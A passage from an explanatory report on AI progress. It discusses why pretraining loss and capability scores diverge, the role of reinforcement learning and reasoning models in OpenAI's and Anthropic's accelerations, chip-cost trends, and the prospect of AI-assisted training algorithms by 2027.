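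Broader measures of ability do not show a matching break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that differences in how well models use longer outputs could explain the mismatch, though this is only a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. That stage can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

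Faster gains in capability scores need not come from AI improving itself either. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that progress at OpenAI became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because agents were still too weak in 2024. Anthropic's progress may have sped up later because it scaled up reinforcement learning later.

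Cheaper chips cannot explain the 2026 jump in pretraining. At the recent rate, a dollar buys only about 35% more computation after nine months, and flat transistor costs would hardly change that. If gw is right, further gains will depend on larger training runs, which will depend first on budgets and later on chip prices. But according to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. Those algorithms could improve models without cheaper chips.
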